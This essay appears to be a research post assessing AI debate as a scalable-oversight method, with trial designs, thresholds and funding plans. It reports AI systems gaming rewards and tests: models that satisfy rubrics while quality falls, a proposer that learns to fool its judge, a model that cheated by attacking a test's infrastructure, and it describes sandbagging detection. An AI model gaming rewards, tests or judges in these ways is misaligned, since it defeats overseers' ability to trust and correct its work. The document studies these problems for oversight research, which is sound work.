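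The judge's accuracy depended heavily on how evenly matched the debaters were, so a much stronger debater could win with the wrong answer. Training the judge only partly fixed this. Self-play keeps the debaters roughly equal overall, but it can't guarantee that they are equally good at every question.

Radhakrishnan concluded that debate "shows promise, in a simple and constrained setting" and recommended continuing. The biggest bottleneck was a shortage of tasks to train and test on. Stronger debaters hadn't clearly helped the judge, which Radhakrishnan attributed mainly to the limits of the models of the time.

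Bowman was also positive, but worried that judges might have blind spots no amount of practice would remove. Even after months of work with NYU's competitive debaters, human judges had confidently chosen the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions. Bowman wanted to run debates next on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that scientists from other fields do badly on even with a search engine and at least 30 minutes. GPT-4 with web search scored only 39%, so it could hardly have helped a judge. Bowman said the team would run the experiments once models were good enough, and hoped that would be soon.

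Models have since gone far past that level. There seems to be no public account of whether Anthropic ran those experiments or why it didn't take debate further. If weak models had been the only obstacle, we'd expect Anthropic to have returned to debate by now. It may have done so without publishing, found other work more useful, or discovered that models which knew the science still argued badly. Radhakrishnan and Bowman made their 2023 statements before anyone knew how things would turn out, so the statements are good evidence of why the first trial was so limited, but much weaker evidence about the years since.

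### The reasons people give now

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gave a different reason in November 2025. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he argued that developers had not really met the problem that scalable oversight is for, because people could still read transcripts and understand what models were doing. Help from a model was useful for some long transcripts, but only because the models had done so much, not because any of it was too complex to follow. He also thought that models were just becoming capable enough for scalable oversight to start working. The essay doesn't name debate, but its reasoning matches both prematurity explanations.

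Hubinger's admission that the problem hadn't yet arrived is fairly credible for late 2025. His company has an interest in believing that it doesn't need an expensive safety method yet, but he adapted the essay from an internal document and was warning that the hard parts of alignment were still to come, which gave him a reason to say the problem had already arrived. The admission is less reliable for the end of 2026, now that models do some research that people struggle to grade.

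At Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues have been more specific about where developers most need methods like debate. They list summaries of long documents or of an agent's work, open-ended research, and questions that involve trade-offs between values. People already ask models to do all of these, which is evidence against the idea that debate is only for the distant future. But researchers who have spent years on debate have a stake in finding uses for it.

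Debate began at OpenAI, but the company's *Safety overview* for Astra doesn't mention it. OpenAI describes alignment training as the "primary lever" for preventing misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional layer. Irving summarises the leading companies' plans more broadly as character training, some form of scalable oversight in which models supervise themselves, and a lot of monitoring. That oversight could include debate, but it could also be just a simple AI grader.

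The careers of debate's inventors are weak evidence about whether it works. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he joined the AI Security Institute mainly to work on policy and left for family reasons. He would still bet on scalable oversight, combined with research on models' personas and on how they learn. But his moves may have held debate back, because a company that loses the people who know a method best is less likely to spend years making it work.

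### Was there ever a fair contest?

A fair test would compare debate with the best alternative on tasks where plain graders fail, with the same computing budget and similar tuning effort for both. No published trial comes close to this. In Anthropic's trial, the debaters never saw each other's arguments, and the baseline was a judge with no arguments to read. Google DeepMind's trial compared debate with plain RLAIF on mathematics. Neither trial tested debate against a grader with a good rubric on a fuzzy task.

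The timing was also bad. In 2023, models argued too poorly for a serious trial of debate. After OpenAI released o1 the following year, companies could get large improvements in mathematics and coding from RLVR. Anyone who wanted the same computers for debate would have had to explain why a two-player game with an unreliable judge was a better use of them.

Irving was asked why AI companies do so little theory, and much of his answer also applies to debate. He says they trust experiments on current models, and every successful experiment makes it harder for researchers to work on anything else. He describes three ways to learn about future models. A company can train the most advanced model it can and study that, design a small experiment to reproduce a problem expected later, or analyse the problem mathematically. Companies mainly do the first. Irving thinks they might turn out to be right,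 but wants someone to pursue the other two as well.

A company that relies on the first approach could look honestly at its own results, drop debate, and still be wrong about how debate would do on harder tasks. Irving also has an interest in this account, because he co-founded an organisation to do work he thinks companies neglect. The account explains only part of what happened, because Google DeepMind found a benefit using current methods and a model that wasn't superhuman, and companies could have run something similar a year or two earlier if they had considered it important.

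### Useful, but not worth the price

Debate may already work well enough to improve rewards, but cost more than the improvement is worth. Unlike the cheaper-rival explanation, this explanation doesn't require simpler methods to do debate's job equally well, as long as a company can tolerate the extra errors and gets more from spending the money elsewhere. And unlike "no need yet", it doesn't assume that current graders are good enough.

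An example with invented numbers shows how the decision could change over time. A company can spend a fixed amount of computing power on more RLVR, which improves the half of its users' tasks that a program can check, or on debate, which improves the quarter that are fuzzy:

| Option | Gain on those tasks | Share of all tasks | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR now | 4 points | 50% | 2 points |
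| Debate now | 2 points | 25% | 0.5 points |
| RLVR later | 0.5 points | 50% | 0.25 points |
| Debate later | 6 points | 25% | 1.5 points |

Debate works in both periods, but RLVR is four times as good an investment now. Later, RLVR has little left to improve and graders miss more errors on fuzzy tasks, so debate becomes six times as good an investment as RLVR, even if debate itself hasn't improved.

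The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial but reasonably strong. In Google DeepMind's trial, debate trained slowly and its advantage at the peak was small, while the methods companies already use kept producing large improvements in both behaviour and capability. For example, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems in a test where they could cheat by attacking the test's own infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this doesn't establish how Astra would behave elsewhere, but such results still give a company less reason to adopt a slower method.

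Price can't be the whole explanation, though, because companies pay for safety when they can see what they are getting. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool-using work for outside customers, at what it calls "significant compute cost". Monitoring flags particular incidents that people can examine. Debate would reduce errors that graders don't notice, and spending on that is much harder to justify, even if those errors matter more. Competition makes it harder still, though Irving thinks even a little coordination by governments could make slower alignment methods feasible.

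If expense is the main obstacle, we would expect companies to adopt the cheapest parts of debate first. Anthropic's use of Mythos 5 as a critic fits this, and so does the self-critique that Irving believes companies use as a reward. But both also fit the explanation that cheaper methods replaced debate. To distinguish the two explanations, someone would have to measure how many errors these methods miss that a trained critic would catch, on the tasks companies train on.

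## Which developments should lead companies to revisit debate?

A company can try debate again without fully settling whether it was premature or failed. It needs evidence that its graders are failing on fuzzy tasks and that debate could now do better. Researchers can measure both, but there are no agreed thresholds, so any cut-off takes some judgement.

### Signs that graders are failing

The clearest sign would be a reward that keeps rising while the quality of the work falls. A company can check for this by having a better judge, too expensive to use at every step, grade the same outputs as the judge that supplies the reward. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this every 20 steps in *Rubric Dropout*, while training small Qwen models on medical and science questions. GPT-4o mini supplied the reward by checking answers against a rubric. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at about 20 times the price, audited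 answers to questions from outside the training data.

On the medical questions, the two judges' scores for the largest model rose together at first. The audited score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72% by step 600. On the science questions, the audited score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

The size of the gap between the judges proves little, because one may be stricter. But a judge that always marks 20 points too low would lower the whole curve by 20 points without making it turn downwards. The auditor's errors could still change as the model's answers change, so experts should check a sample.

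A fall should count only if it is too large to be chance. Suppose experts pass or fail 400 outputs at each of two points in training, and about half pass. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.5 × 0.5/400 + 0.5 × 0.5/400) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

so a fall of less than about 7 points could be noise. A company should worry if audited quality falls further than that while the reward rises, and if the usual repairs don't stop it. The science result is three times over this threshold. The medical one, a fall of about 3 points, is under it.

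*Rubric Dropout* proposes one repair, which is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step so that no trick for satisfying a particular criterion works every time. This needs no extra calls to the judge. At best, it reduced the decline on science from 21.5 points to 16.4, which is useful but leaves about three quarters of the decline. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes repairing faulty rubrics before training starts, and a company could use both methods.

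These were small models with a cheap judge. A frontier developer could pay for a better judge, but that may not be enough. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained model beat its starting version when strong judges applied the rubric, but lost when judges of the same class compared the answers without it. Answers can satisfy every item on a rubric while becoming less precise or less relevant in ways the rubric doesn't cover. Audits should therefore include some comparisons without the rubric.

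A working audit also lets a company stop training at the peak, which takes far fewer resources than debate. The case for debate is stronger if the peak comes early, as it did on the medical questions, or if the audit takes too long to run during training.

Expert audits contain errors too, so a company should also measure how often a critique leads experts to correct themselves. The experts would grade some outputs, read a critique of each, and grade them again. A second group would regrade without critiques, because people catch some mistakes just by rereading. A longer review or later evidence would establish which grades were right.

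In a hypothetical example, each group grades 200 outputs. After reading critiques, the first group corrects 18 wrong verdicts and makes 6 right ones wrong, a net gain of 12, or 6%. The second group corrects 5 and makes 3 wrong, a net gain of 2, or 1%. The critiques themselves then account for a net 5 corrections per 100 outputs. That would be enough to act on, because if experts approve 80 of every 100 outputs and critiques rightly lead them to withdraw five of those approvals, one reward in 16 was going to flawed work.

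There seems to be no published test of this kind on the tasks companies train on, but some evidence points the same way. In TheoPhysEval, physicists found mistakes in their own solutions after a model disagreed with them. Elasky and colleagues ran debates on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. The transcripts exposed tests that didn't match the task descriptions, so the team built a corrected version of the benchmark. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, non-experts who began with less confidence gained more from debate. A company should therefore report results for its confident experts separately, since their mistakes may be the hardest to correct.

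The need for better rewards also grows as other safeguards weaken. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let developers monitor models, including through their visible reasoning, are weakening, some faster than the UK AI Security Institute expected.

### Signs that debate is ready

Even if graders are failing, debate may not be able to help yet. Five measurements would show whether it can:

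| Sign | Measure | Suggested threshold | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critic knows more than the judge | Lead in macro-F1 when both assess the same solutions | 5 points | Three of Elasky and colleagues' five pairings pass |
| The judge checks the critic's claims | Judge's recall when the critic is wrong | Above 50% | About 47% for the larger Qwen judge |
| Long debates stay accurate | Turns before the judge's accuracy drops | 20 | "A couple", according to Irving |
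| The critic can explain itself at length | Decline in the judge's accuracy during training, with critiques of up to 1,000 words | No faster than at 150 words | Untested between 150 words and no limit, which failed |
| Debate works without an answer key | Later audit by experts | 5 points better than the best rival | No result yet |

The first threshold is 5 points because judges in the successful pairings ended up within 3 points of their critics' scores, so a smaller lead could fall within that variation. The second is 50% because a judge below it repeats the critic's errors more often than it catches them. Researchers can test this directly by planting false critiques. Counting how often the judge appears to work through the problem is less reliable, since a judge can write out a check and still copy the critic's verdict.

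The 20-turn threshold is based on the length of the arguments that debate would have to handle. If each round takes two turns and halves the part in dispute, 20 turns can reduce an argument of about 1,000 steps to a single step. A research report could easily contain an argument that long. For 90% of such debates to finish without a mistake, the debaters would have to get each turn right about 99.5% of the time.

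A thousand words is about two pages, enough to explain a fairly subtle flaw. The threshold concerns how fast the judge gets worse because of a result Kenton and colleagues found when they handicapped their judge. In three-turn debate, the handicapped judge started out less accurate than the normal judge did in two-turn debate, but its accuracy fell at about the same rate, and the proposer ended up almost as accurate as with the normal judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level.

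### Signs that companies should look elsewhere

Debate would be hard to justify if a simpler method did as well. A company can measure this as the share of debate's benefit that the simpler method recovers:

(rival's audited score − RLAIF's score) / (debate's audited score − RLAIF's score)

If RLAIF scores 60%, a rival method 69% and debate 70%, the rival achieves 90% of debate's improvement over RLAIF. The remaining percentage point probably wouldn't justify training a second player.

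The evidence so far is mixed. One untrained critique did as well as a full debate when the goal was only accurate grading, but in Google DeepMind's preliminary training runs, a frozen critic did no better than RLAIF. Adding a second consultant didn't close the gap on code, but the second consultant only gives the judge another advocate for the solution. A fairer comparison would be a single grader that could use debate's whole compute budget for longer reasoning, a better rubric and more votes.

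Evidence that the benefit vanishes as the debaters pull further ahead of the judge would also count against debate. If the judge is the previous generation of model, the gap that matters most is about one generation. Debate won't work with that judge if it stops helping before the gap gets that wide, but if it stops helping somewhere between one and two generations, a company could still use it by upgrading the judge with each new generation.

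The evidence on this also conflicts. An extra turn helped Google DeepMind's handicapped judge, while the smallest judge in Carro and colleagues' experiment did no better than chance after a debate. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2022 study by William Saunders and others in which larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise but were also better critics. Whether debate keeps helping depends partly on which of these two abilities grows faster.

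### A trial that could decide it

The existing results come from different models, tasks and rules, so they are hard to combine. A single trial could replace much of the guesswork. It would train the same starting model in three ways, with the same weaker judge and the same computing budget:

- RLAIF. The judge grades each output alone. Because this needs less computation per step, the developer can spend the rest on more votes, longer reasoning by the judge or a better rubric.
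- Fixed critic. A frozen copy of the starting model criticises each output, under a prompt that the developer has refined with care.
- Trained debate. The critic learns alongside the proposer. Kenton and colleagues found that versions allowing draws did no better than RLAIF, so the trial should start without them.

The task needs to be fuzzy but still leave experts a way to find out later who was right. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects that finished after the model's training cutoff. The model could receive a project's code, notes and early results, then write a report on what the evidence supports and which experiment should come next. Months later, experts who know how the project turned out would grade the reports without knowing which method produced them.

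The delay gives later experiments time to expose mistakes and stops the developer from tuning any of the methods against the audit. But experts will then grade each report knowing how things turned out, and a careful report can turn out wrong through bad luck. They should therefore grade whether its conclusions followed from the evidence available at the time, and use the outcome mainly to decide where to look for errors.

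The developer should choose in advance which training step to audit. Picking each method's best step afterwards would hide the decline that makes RLAIF risky on tasks with no answer key. The developer should also run each method several times, since one lucky run could otherwise decide the result.

A large company could afford the audit. If experts graded 1,000 reports per method and spent two hours on each, the three methods would take 6,000 hours, or $900,000 at an assumed $150 an hour.

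Here are some invented results, given as the share of reports that experts consider sound:

| Result | RLAIF | Fixed critic | Trained debate | Explanation favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three do well | 91% | 91% | 92% | No need yet |
| Debate leads | 60% | 64% | 72% | Prematurity, and the wait is over |
| The fixed critic keeps up | 60% | 71% | 72% | Cheaper rival |
| Debate falls behind | 60% | 61% | 54% | Not ready, or does not work |

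With 1,000 reports per method, a lead of 72% for debate to 64% for the fixed critic has a margin of error of about 4 points, ignoring differences between training runs. That would be strong evidence that the critic needs training. If the fixed critic scored 71%, debate's true advantage would probably lie between −3 and 5 points. The company should therefore decide beforehand on the smallest advantage that would justify training the critic. If that is 5 points, a result of 72% to 71% would be a good reason to choose the fixed critic.

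The judge's verdicts would help to explain a bad result. For example, experts might consider only 54% of the debate-trained model's reports sound. If the judge approved 90% of the reports, the proposer had probably learned to fool it. If the judge approved only 10%, the critic had probably learned to make it reject sound reports.

To tell whether debate was premature or doesn't work, the developer would need to know whether the critic knew more than the judge and whether both players improved. If either answer is no, it should repeat the trial with the next generation of models. If, for example, RLAIF then scores 62%, the fixed critic 64% and debate 71%, the earlier trial failed because it was premature. If debate scores 54% again, even though both players learned and the judge could follow them, that is good evidence that debate doesn't work.

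Repeating the trial with a stronger starting model and the same judge would show whether the benefit persists when the gap in ability between them is wider. It still couldn't show whether debate works on tasks that no expert can grade, even in hindsight.

### How early to start

A company that waits for clear signs of need before spending anything on debate may start too late, because delayed audits take months and the method takes time to build. Google DeepMind's successful training runs came eight years after the 2018 proposal, though few people worked on debate in that time.

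Irving told 80,000 Hours that he thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two to three years, though it could take 10 or 20. He also expects people to still be arguing about the timing a week before someone trains a superintelligent model. If so, a company that waits for agreement before revisiting debate will start too late. Irving would like to see curves that track models' progress on tasks without verifiable answers, but he doesn't know of any, which makes it harder to predict when companies will need debate.

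Research on debate is much cheaper than using it to train a frontier model, so a company can start the research long before it commits to the method. For example, suppose that research costs $50 million, and that a company which needs debate and doesn't have it loses $2 billion. (These numbers are invented.) If the research is certain to succeed, it pays for itself when the chance of needing debate is above

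50 / 2,000 = 2.5%

If it has only a 50% chance of success, the threshold rises to 5%. "Needing debate" means that graders fail and nothing cheaper fixes them, so someone confident in the alternatives could reasonably put the chance of needing debate below either threshold.

If debate made training 2 to 10 times slower, the range that Irving thinks companies might accept during a pause, a run that normally takes three months would take between 6 and 30 months. A six-month pause would be long enough for a run with a twofold slowdown but not a tenfold one, and too short to both invent the method and train with it. Researchers therefore have to reduce the slowdown from tenfold to twofold before the pause.

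Applying debate only to fuzzy tasks would also reduce the cost. If those tasks take up 10% of a training run's computation and debate makes that part 10 times slower, the whole run needs

0.9 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9

times as much computation. With a twofold slowdown, it needs only 1.1 times as much. These figures are invented too, and the cost would rise as fuzzy tasks became a larger part of training.

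The main argument for waiting is that another method may meet the need first. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan at Transluce, a research organisation, to train a model specifically to answer questions about how other models behave, using the results of many automated experiments. For instance, to find out whether a model sandbags (deliberately does badly when it thinks it is being tested), a program gives it the same tasks with and without a label saying that this is a safety evaluation, then measures the difference in the quality of its work. The oversight model learns to predict such results, and developers can always get the true result by running the program.

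If this works, developers could detect some kinds of misbehaviour without a debate. It wouldn't replace debate entirely. In Steinhardt's example, a language model rates the quality of the answers, so a bad grader could still distort the result. An experiment on a model's behaviour also doesn't show whether the model's research report reached the right conclusion. The method is still a plan and has to go through its own stages of testing.

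Research on debate also competes with these alternatives for experienced alignment researchers, who are scarce. Two years spent stabilising a two-player game are two years not spent building better audits. The work could also become obsolete, since a word limit that suits current critic models may be useless for later ones.

A company can limit that risk by starting with work that will be useful whichever method works best. Finished research projects with expert grades would be just as useful for testing rubrics or an oversight model as for testing debate. Checking whether the critic knows more than the judge doesn't require a training run. If a company finds a fuzzy task on which audited quality falls despite the usual repairs, and the critic passes that check, it has enough reason to run the three-way trial. It shouldn't wait until models can debate for 20 turns, because a shorter debate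 may already improve the reward.

### Why Resolution wants to start now

Resolution, the nonprofit Irving co-founded, is betting that it is worth starting early. Its founders come from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, which studies how neural networks learn. They want to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, and at least ten times more if the early work succeeds. They hope to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

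Their main reason is timing. They think superintelligence may arrive within a few years, and that AI companies' experiments are unlikely to show in advance whether it will be safe. They also think automated research has recently become practical, because coding agents can now run experiments and frontier models can do research mathematics, so most of the money would have to pay for computation as well as people.

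They want one large organisation partly to speed up the exchange of ideas. If separate groups learned from one another every six months and superintelligence arrived in three years, the groups would have only six chances to build on each other's results. Researchers in a single organisation could also share the cost of the security that AI companies may demand before giving outsiders access to unreleased models.

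Resolution is betting on debate alongside work on how models learn, game theory and the personalities that models acquire in training. Its founders expect these approaches to fill one another's gaps. They point out that debate is useless if its safe equilibria exist in theory but practical training can't reach them, and a theory of learning might show which equilibria training will reach. Pfau, now one of the founders, had already identified this as missing in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (2025), and said then that researchers were "pretty far from such results".

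An organisation raising this much money has an obvious interest in making the problem look urgent. But its founders say that every one of their bets could fail, and that they aren't confident automated research will work in time. If the missing theory is as shallow as Irving hopes, good researchers might solve an important part of it in six months or a year. If developing it takes decades of deep mathematics, starting now won't produce a usable method within two or three years, though the work might show that companies need to slow down.

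Resolution chose to stay outside the AI companies partly so that it could speak freely if it found only obstacles. But the companies have the frontier models, training systems and fuzzy tasks that a full-scale trial would need. Irving expects Resolution to show in theory or in small experiments which algorithms work, and then to ask the companies to try them at scale.
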